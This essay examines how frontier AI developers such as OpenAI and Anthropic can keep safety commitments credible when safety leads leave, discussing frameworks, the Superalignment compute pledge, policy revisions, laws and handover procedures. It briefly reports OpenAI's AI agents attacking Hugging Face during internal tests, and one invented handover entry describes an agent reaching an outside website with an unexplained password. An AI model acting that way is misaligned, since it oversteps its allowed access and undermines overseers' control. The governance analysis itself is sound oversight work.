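# Keeping an AI company's safety work credible after its leaders leave: handovers, reporting lines and board oversight

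## What is at risk when a safety leader leaves

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many have published a safety framework, a set of rules setting out the tests and safeguards that different model capabilities require. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, identifies nine companies whose frameworks have capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which extra duties begin. The safety lead is the senior employee responsible for this work, whatever their title. At OpenAI the title has been head of safety systems, and Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Officer.

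Safety leads change often. Lilian Weng left her post as OpenAI's safety lead in 2024 to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that her successor, Johannes Heidecke, told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving too, during a reorganisation that joined the safety and research teams, and that Saachi Jain became interim head. Within weeks the company's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had also left. *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* (Tom's Guide) lists these exits but warns against assuming a shared motive, since people leave companies for many reasons. That caution seems right, because outsiders rarely learn why someone resigned. They can often learn more by asking what the company can still do without that person.

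### The weeks before a release

A safety lead's duties are easiest to see in the run-up to a model's release, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes in some detail. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement.

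The work begins with automated evaluations of each new model the framework covers. Staff compare the model's scores with warning thresholds they set beforehand. They test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because a determined attacker would try to get around the refusals. The results go into a Capabilities Report.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several functions, then reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. "High" means that the model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and "Critical" means that it opens a new route. The group can also ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work or attacks on the model by human experts. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a score below the warning line does not rule out that the model has crossed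 a threshold.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It describes how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The advisory group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

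These details may change because OpenAI is rewriting the framework after its own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, still includes the advisory group and the board committee, but in looser wording, such as that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

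OpenAI has divided the safety lead's job. Its Safety Systems organisation handles evaluations, safeguards and deployment decisions, and OpenAI has advertised for a programme manager there to track safety reviews and tables of open risks through each launch. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), a head of preparedness worked in the same organisation and was responsible for determining when a model needs further safeguards or restrictions. OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* listing also includes guiding how colleagues interpret test results and making sure the results inform launch decisions. That is a smaller role than making the decisions, but a job advertisement describes what the employer hopes for, so the holder's real influence could be larger or smaller than the text suggests.

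Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power than OpenAI's safety lead, who is a senior adviser. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the officer the job of approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviewing major contracts, overseeing whether the safety work has enough resources, receiving reports of non-compliance, interpreting the policy and proposing changes to it. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it, then the chief executive and the officer together make the final determination and send it to the board and an outside trust. The officer therefore holds a decision right, which is a recognised power to approve, delay or stop something. When the officer leaves, Anthropic loses one of its two decision-makers.

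Above the executives are several bodies with long names:

- The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business.
- OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) runs that business for profit, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board, oversees safety and can delay or halt releases.
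- Anthropic's board of directors approves changes to the company's scaling policy.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) consists of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, who can elect a majority of its board.

Oversight bodies rely largely on the company for information. When OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, it said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that company leadership would brief the committee on the evaluations for major releases, and that the committee would have regular contact with the safety and security teams. When the safety lead changes, someone new therefore prepares or supplies much of what the directors hear.

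### Four separate losses

When a safety lead leaves, the company can lose knowledge (which risks are open, and why it made past decisions), authority (the standing to delay a release), resources (staff and computing power) and the trust of outsiders. It can easily lose or regain one of these without the others, so even a strong successor may not restore them all.

When a safety leader leaves, a company can lose knowledge of unresolved problems, the authority to delay a launch, the staff and computing time for safety work, or public confidence in that work. Any one of these can be lost while the others remain. Suppose a safety lead resigns three weeks before a launch, with one biology test result still in dispute. If she leaves no record of the dispute, her successor can still halt the launch but won't know there is a reason to. If she leaves a complete record but the company makes her successor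 ask the head of product before delaying anything, the successor knows about the dispute but can't halt the launch alone. If the successor keeps that authority, the two engineers who could rerun the test might still move to another project and take their computing time with them. Even if the work carries on exactly as before, people outside the company can't tell that the process is sound if the company announces only that she has left.

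Companies already do something to prevent the loss of knowledge. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports its advisory group receives, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. Such records can easily omit how close a decision was. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for automated AI research. It acknowledged in the same notice that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic published a separate risk report on the model, which preserves some of the reasoning. But a successor who inherits only the conclusion will lack the assessors' knowledge of which piece of evidence nearly changed it.

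A new safety leader inherits the formal authority of the post. Anthropic's next officer, for example, gains joint approval of Risk Reports on the first day. But a new leader still has to earn busy executives' willingness to listen. That willingness matters more where the safety lead only advises, as at OpenAI, because leadership can reject a recommendation and will probably find that harder when it comes from someone who has been right before. An interim lead, who fills the post until the company appoints a permanent successor, has had little time to earn it. In the July 2026 memo that PYMNTS quoted, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had "come down greatly". A vacancy of a few weeks can therefore span a whole release.

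Resources are the hardest of the four to see from outside. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. Researchers who want to train faster will always have a use for that capacity, so someone senior has to defend it. Staff can also move while the written duties stay the same. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, lists the Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Those groups may do the work just as well, but someone who read only the governance framework would not know that the duties had moved.

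A company can lose trust even when it replaces a safety leader promptly. When OpenAI's lead on catastrophic risk stepped down in April 2025, a spokesperson said that the Safety Advisory Group had already been working under another leader for two months. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out that the framework OpenAI published that month did not identify the group's members. Outsiders had to learn that the group had a new leader from a spokesperson's reply to a journalist.

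Outsiders can also make the opposite error, which is probably more dangerous. They can stay confident because a famous name is on the staff page, long after the team behind it has shrunk.

### What makes a commitment credible

A safety commitment is credible when outsiders have reason to expect the company to keep it, even to its own disadvantage and regardless of who leads its safety work.

Outsiders learn very little from a kept safety promise unless the company had to give something up to keep it. A developer that tests a harmless model and releases it on schedule has kept its word, but a developer that did not care about safety would do the same. Outsiders learn more when a company gives up a launch date, revenue, computing power or a lead over a rival. In 2026, OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Outsiders have only the company's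 word for the reason, but they can see that the model has not come out. The decision still stood in November, four months after Heidecke's departure became public, which is some evidence that the commitment did not depend on him. It is hard to say how much, because OpenAI was still answering for the Hugging Face attack. A release that went wrong in those months would have been unusually damaging, so a similar decision in a quieter year would be a better test.

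A safety promise that depends on one respected person fails when someone else takes over her post. If outsiders believe that a developer will not release a dangerous model because its safety lead would never allow it, they are assuming that she will stay and that she can stop a release. She may resign, and the company can remove her or take away her power to stop a release, since it decides who manages her, what she may veto and whether she keeps her job. The company therefore controls the person who is supposed to hold it to its promise. The promise is really the company's only if outsiders would still have reason to expect the same decision if a competent stranger took over her job tomorrow.

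A respected safety lead can resign in protest, so outsiders can reasonably infer from her staying that conditions are probably tolerable. But resignation is a crude signal because she can send it only once, it may come after the decision that mattered, and outsiders will struggle to tell it from a resignation over pay, health or a better offer.

The promise can also fail if she stays, because her superiors can overrule her or the company can rewrite it. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its scaling policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Before version 3, Anthropic committed to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic still says it will delay development as needed, but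 only if it is building a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also added the Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic's revision let down anyone who had relied on the earlier promise, even if the company's argument for it is persuasive. No safety leader had to resign for this to happen. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT, so a safety lead who stays may be the one who proposes the change.

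Safeguards can also weaken without any change to the written policy. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It may do so only if the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI acknowledges it publicly, and its safeguards remain stricter than the other developer's. A safety lead could follow the framework exactly and still oversee weaker protection than outsiders had expected.

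A company that wants its commitments to outlast its leaders should first tie safety duties to posts and published documents, because nobody can hand over a duty that exists only in one person's habits. It can then plan the succession and handover, decide whom the safety lead reports to, and equip the board to oversee the work while the post changes hands. It also needs separate plans for founders, whose departure can unsettle control of the company itself. Most of the remaining work falls to departing staff, who may not be free to speak, and to regulators and the public, who have to judge from outside whether the commitments still hold.

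## Tying safety duties to posts and published documents

A written safety duty needs to specify who decides and on what evidence. It also needs to specify who decides when that person is away, what resources come with the post, how long a decision may take and who may change the rules. Companies often write the first two provisions with some care, but when someone resigns they rely mostly on the others.

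The clause below is for an imaginary developer. Each line guards against a particular way for a promise to fail.

| Text of the clause | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The Head of Safety decides whether a new model is safe enough to release. | After a resignation, each executive assumes that somebody else now has the decision. |
| The Head decides on a written report of the model's test results and safeguards, no more than 30 days old. | A hurried successor approves a release on the strength of a summary, or of tests on an earlier version. |
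| While the post is vacant, the Deputy Head decides. Nobody responsible for launching the model may act as deputy. | The decision drifts to the head of product. |
| The safety team receives 50,000 chip-hours of computing each quarter. Any executive who withholds part of this explains why to the board in writing. | The team keeps its name and its duties but can't run its experiments. |
| The Head decides within ten working days. The company does not release the model before then. | A launch goes ahead because nobody answered, or a dispute drags on without a decision. |
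| The company publishes the holder's name, and any vacancy, within five working days. | Outsiders go on trusting a post that nobody holds. |
| Only the board may change this clause. The company publishes each change, with reasons, 30 days before it takes effect. | Executives rewrite the rule in the week when it would have stopped a launch. |

Exact rules make small breaches detectable, though an obvious objection is that AI changes too quickly for them. Anthropic's first scaling policy required a round of tests every three months. The company later concluded that this short interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, which was probably sensible. In the same review, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It could identify so small a breach only because the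 policy set a specific interval, which a promise to test regularly would not have done.

### The 20% pledge

OpenAI's best-known safety promise failed because it specified little beyond an amount. In July 2023 the company created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

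Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, who said it had never received anything close to the promised share. They said the team got a much smaller amount through the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that the company's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budget rounds. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment and has not, as far as is publicly known, produced figures that contradict the sources' account.

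It is surprisingly hard to say how far OpenAI fell short. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and offered several possible readings. The differences between them are large. Suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
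| 20% in each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% in each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% at first, the rest at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

OpenAI dissolved the team after about ten months. By then it owed the team roughly 17 units if it had promised 20% in each year, about 4 if it had promised 5% in each year, and less than 1 if the promise let it leave most of the work until the end. Under the last version, a company could give the team almost nothing for three years without breaking its promise.

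OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the pledge would shrink as a proportion of the company's total with every new data centre. If capacity had grown fivefold, for example, the pledge would have amounted to 4% of the new total.

Without written terms, the team's share of computing depended on someone senior arguing for it. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with the standing to do that, and he lost that standing well before he resigned. In November 2023 he joined other directors in voting to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources said that the team's access to computing then got worse. Another disputed this and said that the shortage went back to the team's beginning. If that source is right, even a co-founder with a seat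 on the board could not get the team the computing it was promised. That would be a stronger argument for written terms than the more familiar account, in which the team lost computing after it lost Sutskever's support.

OpenAI said that the work would continue inside its research teams after the dissolution. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said that this integration had begun weeks earlier, so the two resignations may not have caused it. Leike's public criticism that his team had struggled for compute fits Kahn's reporting. Putting safety researchers beside the people who build the models is defensible, but it left no dedicated team to receive the pledged compute. OpenAI could have kept counting safety research in other teams towards the 20%, and nobody outside the company could have checked the figure.

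The model clause would have helped in some ways. A fixed amount per quarter would have matched the way OpenAI already budgeted, and each refusal would have required a letter to the board. Bob McGrew, then a vice president of research, told the team that its requests had failed, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Under the clause, they would have had to give their reasons to people outside the research organisation. But the clause would not have guaranteed the chips. Several directors lost their seats when Altman returned, so the letters would have gone to a largely new board with good reason to avoid another fight with the chief executive.

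### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's written rules are much more detailed now than they were in 2023, but they are split between two documents of different legal weight. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 is the company's own policy. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is what OpenAI presents to regulators in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer document, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

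The *Preparedness Framework* gives the central judgements to the Safety Advisory Group. A group has an advantage over a single safety lead because it can lose a member and still meet, but no one person has to answer for its advice.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the group a smaller role. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, "as informed by" recommendations from the group and from external experts, "as available and appropriate". That last phrase may apply only to the external experts, but if it also covers the group, OpenAI could accept a risk without the group's recommendation.

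Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's compliance with the terms of its 2025 restructuring, calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. It lists what is missing:

- The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to stop developing a model further once it reaches the Critical level. The newer document has no such rule.
- OpenAI committed in the older document to work with third parties on tests. In the newer one it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts.
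- The older document covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. The newer one applies mostly to models that it has released.

These omissions matter. The last is probably the most serious, because the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during internal tests, before any release. Still, "watered-down" is not quite fair to the whole of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers more kinds of harm than the older *Preparedness Framework*, even though it commits OpenAI to doing less about them. It defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the older document's. It also has sections on manipulation of the public and on loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, along with most of its risk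 levels for loss of control.

OpenAI's framework is also vague about who may change it. The Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and "executive leadership" may all propose updates. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates the framework needs. OpenAI then presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". The heading of this part refers to an approval process, but no approver is named in the text. Having so many proposers is a real strength, because losing any one of them does little damage. But a new safety lead who objected to a change could not tell from the document who had the power to stop it.

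OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has legal force, refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary *Preparedness Framework* for further detail on who decides about releases. That question matters most after a resignation, and much of the answer is in the voluntary document.

The voluntary one was out of date by September 2026. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not updated it for 17 months, although it had committed to review the text at least once a year. A review that changed nothing might satisfy that commitment, but the text predated the October 2025 restructuring, so it did not describe the company's present legal form or the committee's power to require safeguards.

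The lack of a deadline did more harm. OpenAI had not specified safeguards for models at the Critical level because it intended to update the framework before any model got there. In 2026 it designated its model GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cyber capability before it had written the update. The company isolated its testing environments, restricted the model's access to networks and added monitoring. Not For Private Gain calls these measures improvised. They may still have been good measures, and OpenAI did slow its training while it worked on them. But staff had to invent the rules for their most dangerous model in the same summer that the head of safety systems announced his exit, which is the kind of situation that writing rules early is meant to prevent. The looser description of its process that OpenAI published in November does not fill the gap.

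### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic assigns more safety duties to a single post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who must approve its Risk Reports along with the chief executive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve the report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' models already impose similar risks. This is a sensible rule, because an executive under pressure from competitors will find that argument attractive.

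The policy also lets staff report a suspected breach to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, staff must also be able to take it to a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on reports of possible breaches, whether or not an investigation has confirmed them, so a new officer can't easily hide complaints left over from the previous one.

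Anthropic commits to maintaining the post, but the policy has no deputy, no rule for a vacancy and no time limit for filling one. If the officer resigned a week before a Risk Report was due, the report would lack one of its two required approvals. Anthropic could delay the report and might then miss its limit of six months between reports, or the chief executive could quickly appoint a replacement. The chief executive might also approve the report alone and argue that the policy allowed it, because the officer, whose duties include interpreting the policy, would not be there to disagree. Anthropic could fix this by adding a sentence to the policy that names a deputy.

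The provision on resources also lacks detail. The officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", without a set amount. By contrast, OpenAI's Superalignment team had a percentage it could cite when it complained about resources.

Two people are publicly known to have held the post. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and then chief technology officer. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* reproduces the notice. The policy released at the same time expanded the officer's duties, so the post was stronger after its first change of holder. But this handover was an easy test, because both men were founders with another senior job and McCandlish stayed at the company, where Kaplan could ask him about anything he had not written down.

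It is less clear who holds the post now, because the policy does not include a name. The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires*, published in November 2026, still lists Kaplan as chief science officer and does not mention the scaling post. It describes McCandlish as responsible for the policies meant to reduce the technology's risks, which might mean the officer's job or something else. Outsiders should be able to find out who can refuse to approve Anthropic's next model without having to guess from a magazine profile.

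According to the same profile, each founder's shares are worth more than $20 billion. Anthropic bars its external reviewers from having any financial interest in the company, and does not allow family members or romantic partners of its staff to be reviewers. It sets no such condition for the officer, and perhaps could not for an executive it pays partly in shares. But if a founder still holds the post, the person approving a release has a very large personal stake in it.

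The person holding a safety post matters more when the rules leave more to judgement, and Anthropic's rules now leave more than they used to. Its 2023 policy relied on tests that the company specified in advance. In 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to argue, from the best evidence available at the time, that a model was still far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the company's red lines now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan". Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.

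A fixed test protects nobody once it stops measuring the danger. But replacing the officer who applies a fixed test does not much change the result, whereas two competent officers who weigh the same evidence may disagree about whether a model is safe. The more a framework relies on judgement, the more its commitments change when a new officer takes over. Anthropic therefore needs a named deputy, and a record of how the officer decided close cases, more than it did in 2023.

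### A weaker promise under the same leaders

Anthropic's founders were still in charge when the company dropped its best-known promise in February 2026. All seven were still there in April, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026).

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* summarizes the earlier policy as a commitment to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless Anthropic could be sure the model would be safe. The policy's wording was always a little softer. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic allowed for a model needing stronger safeguards that were not ready, and undertook to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were.

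Anthropic's main reason for dropping the commitment was competition from less careful developers. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". In place of the commitment, Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' protection, and to delay its own models until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can make a strong case for that model's safety. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification reassures only people who already trust Anthropic's leaders to use it.

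An Anthropic employee gave a more candid defence in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee expected some readers to be upset that the company was moving away from binding itself in advance, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The old text even included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This fairly answers the charge of deception, but it is a poor defence of the earlier promise because it implies that people should not have relied on that promise so heavily.

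*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, cautiously sides with Anthropic. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it won't follow. It welcomes the Risk Reports and the public roadmap of safety goals, but notes that both still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It worries most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

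GovAI is right about honesty, but its argument proves less than it seems to. Anthropic made its promise in 2023 for a situation in which keeping it would hurt the company, most likely because of competition. The company dropped the promise as that situation approached, so people who relied on it learned that it would hold only until it was about to matter. Anthropic wrote that no developer had so far paused while others with weak protections went ahead, but that this looked likely enough to prepare for.

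Anthropic did at least make the change publicly, under a new version number and with its reasons attached. The value of this practice is clearer in smaller changes that outsiders would otherwise have missed. In May 2025 the company amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal a model. It said that insiders contributed little to the dangers in question. In July 2026 it stopped promising to share the complete Risk Report with all staff who have ordinary clearance and promised it to at least 200 employees instead, saying that a fast-growing company has to protect some very sensitive details. Because Anthropic publishes its reasons beside the list of changes, readers can disagree with them, which they couldn't do if the company simply replaced the file on its website.

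Publication stops a company from weakening a promise quietly, but it does little against leaders who are willing to weaken it openly. To guard against that, the company needs a rule that makes the policy harder to loosen than to tighten. For instance, the board could keep the power to strengthen the policy at once but need the consent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it now only has to consult, to weaken it. A weaker rule might also apply only to models whose training had not yet begun, so that executives could not loosen it for a current model. With these limits, a mistaken rule would take longer to remove, and staff might break it in the meantime. A company could reduce that risk by allowing temporary exceptions, if it published each one with an end date.

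### What the law adds

A company's leaders can abandon a voluntary safety framework whenever they want, but California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, partly limits this. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must review the framework every year and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

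The sum is small for companies of this size. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $30 billion in April 2026, according to Observer, or about $1 million every 18 minutes. The statute probably matters more for turning a broken promise into a legal question. Not For Private Gain mentions claims that OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It reports only that the claims were made, which is not evidence of a violation. Under a purely voluntary policy, though, the same critics could have accused the company only of bad faith.

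SB 53 lets the developer decide most of what its framework contains. The developer must describe its internal governance, but it need not give any particular post the power to stop a release. A company is unlikely to break a framework that promises little, so its lawyers have good reason to prefer "may" to "will" and a department to a named post. OpenAI's two documents fit that pattern, since the one that exposes it to penalties has the softer commitments on outside testing and on stopping development. That doesn't prove the motive, and OpenAI's explanation is that the voluntary document can use different definitions and evolve with the science.

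New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety rules and answer for them.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers more of a company's organisation. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that accept its safety chapter commit to defining who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them and who checks the work. They also commit to giving those people suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The Superalignment team lacked this kind of commitment on computing power, though "suitable" is as open to dispute as "20%" was.

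OpenAI's published response to these duties assigns responsibility to companies rather than individuals. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian act, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, overseen by its directors, is responsible for complying with the European code. This allocation stays in place whoever leaves, and it gives regulators a legal entity to fine. But engineers can't use it to find out who can stop a launch planned for the next day.

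None of these laws appears to require a developer to tell regulators or the public that a responsible person has left. California's duty to publish applies to changes in the framework's text, so if the Head of Preparedness resigns and the framework still lists the post, the company has nothing to publish, even if the post stays empty for a year. If the company abolishes the post, it has to update the framework only if it considers the change material, and at OpenAI the legal department makes that assessment. A legislature could close the gap by requiring each developer to name the post whose holder can delay a release, name its deputy, and report any vacancy within a few days. Developers could also easily adopt such a rule themselves by adding a line to the frameworks they already publish.

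## Planning the succession and carrying out the handover

A company can do most of the work of replacing a safety lead before anyone resigns. It has much less time afterwards, because a departing leader may give only two weeks' notice and spend most of it on the next release. A workable procedure runs in this order:

- Before anyone resigns, the company names a deputy and gives that person the access and practice to do the job. The board approves an emergency successor.
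- On the day the leader gives notice, the chief executive tells the board. The company gives full decision rights, in writing, to an interim holder. It also freezes changes to the safety framework.
- Before the last day, the leader finishes a handover file, works alongside the interim holder and speaks privately with a director.
- Within a few days of the departure, the company publishes who now holds each duty.
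- After 30 days and again after 90, the board reviews how the handover went.

No frontier developer appears to have published a procedure like this, although British banks and American airlines have to follow parts of it.

### Before anyone resigns

A deputy is useful only if she can already do the job. She needs permission to see everything the leader sees, including the hazardous details of biology tests. She also needs experience making real decisions, so the leader might let her run one release in four from start to finish. An easier check is for the leader to take two weeks' holiday during an ordinary release and not answer messages. Anything staff can't do during that time shows what access or experience the deputy still needs.

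A deputy this good is expensive and will soon get offers from other companies, so she may leave. The company would then need a new deputy, but the leader would still be there to train one. That is much easier than looking for a new leader while the post is empty.

Senior safety staff sometimes leave together, as Sutskever and Leike did at OpenAI, so a deputy may not be available to replace the safety lead. The board should therefore approve an emergency successor from outside the safety lead's team, perhaps the head of security, who could take over for a few weeks if both left. The board should make this choice because a safety lead may resign after a dispute with the chief executive, who might then prefer someone more agreeable. Directors should review the choice twice a year and check that the person would still accept.

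### From the resignation to the last day

The board needs to hear about the resignation at once because a planned overlap of two weeks can shrink to an afternoon. If the leader is joining a competitor, the company has a good security reason to end her access to its systems that day. A director who knows about the resignation can still call her after that. Moves between competitors are common. John Schulman, a co-founder who led work on alignment at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. OpenAI later hired its Head of Preparedness from Anthropic.

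The interim holder's letter of appointment can be as short as this invented example: "Until the board appoints a permanent successor, Ana Ruiz holds every power of the Head of Safety, including the power to delay a release. Only the board may reduce these powers." Without such terms, the interim holder will probably refer hard decisions to the chief executive, who also wants to launch on time.

An interim safety lead who hopes to keep the job has a reason to please whoever makes the permanent appointment. Guoli Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Passing Probation*, found that interim chief executives at American listed companies tended to make reported earnings look better than they were, which improved their chances of promotion. An interim safety lead could similarly approve a launch to show that she is easy to work with. The board can reduce this temptation by making the permanent appointment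 itself and guaranteeing her old job if she isn't chosen.

Freezing the framework is the most debatable step, and OpenAI's recent history has an example on each side. In April 2025 the company published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, about three weeks after its Head of Preparedness had left the post. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was glad overall to see an update. But he criticised OpenAI for quietly dropping a promise to test versions of its models further trained to do well in risky fields such as bioengineering, as Obsolete reported. A freeze would have kept the promise in place until a new head could defend or oppose the change. A spokesperson said that the departing head had been closely involved in preparing the new version, so he may have agreed with all of it. In that case OpenAI could have published it while he was still there to answer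 for it.

During a leadership handover, a company should freeze only changes that weaken its safety framework. Constantin reported a rewrite of OpenAI's framework in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and about six weeks after the company's head of safety systems told staff he was leaving. A freeze on every change would have kept in place rules that OpenAI already knew were inadequate. The board should decide which changes weaken the framework, since executives will rarely describe their own proposals that way.

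During the overlap, the interim holder should make the decisions while the leader watches and advises. Leaders often keep making the decisions themselves, out of conscientiousness, and their successors learn little from watching.

The private conversation with a director lets the leader say what she would not put in writing. The director might ask which decision she would reverse, what she requested and didn't get, and whether anyone overruled her. No executive should attend or see the notes. An ordinary exit interview with the personnel department can't replace this conversation, because its notes may go to the managers she criticizes.

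### After the departure

The public statement should name who now holds each duty, because a company can name a successor without giving that person everything the predecessor did. To take an invented example, it might say that Ana Ruiz now approves releases, that Tom Lind runs the biology tests, and that nobody is in charge of incidents but the company expects to appoint someone by 1 June. Admitting the gap would be embarrassing, but it would make the rest of the statement easier to believe.

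At the 30-day review, the interim holder tells the board what was missing from the handover file, while the former leader still remembers enough to fill the gaps. The company could pay her to answer questions for a few hours, unless she has joined a rival. By 90 days, the board can compare the safety team's staff, computing power and overdue promises with those of the previous quarter. This could reveal a decline that nobody decided on and the company would not have announced, such as the team shrinking by a third.

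### The handover file

The handover file is the departing leader's written record of open risks, pending decisions and promises not yet kept. The entries below are invented, but they show how specific a useful file has to be.

| What the file lists | An invented entry |
|---|---|
| Open incidents | In May an agent reached an outside website during a test. We closed the route but still don't know where it got the password. |
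| Models near a capability threshold | We placed the new model below the biology threshold, but two of five assessors disagreed. Another week of testing would probably settle it. |
| Exceptions granted | The coding team may run tests without full monitoring until 30 June. I would not renew this. |
| Promises with dates | We said we would publish the outside test results by 15 September. Nobody has started. |
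| Outside testers' contacts | Dr Osei leads the outside cyber tests. She needs the model three weeks before release, and last time we gave her four days. |
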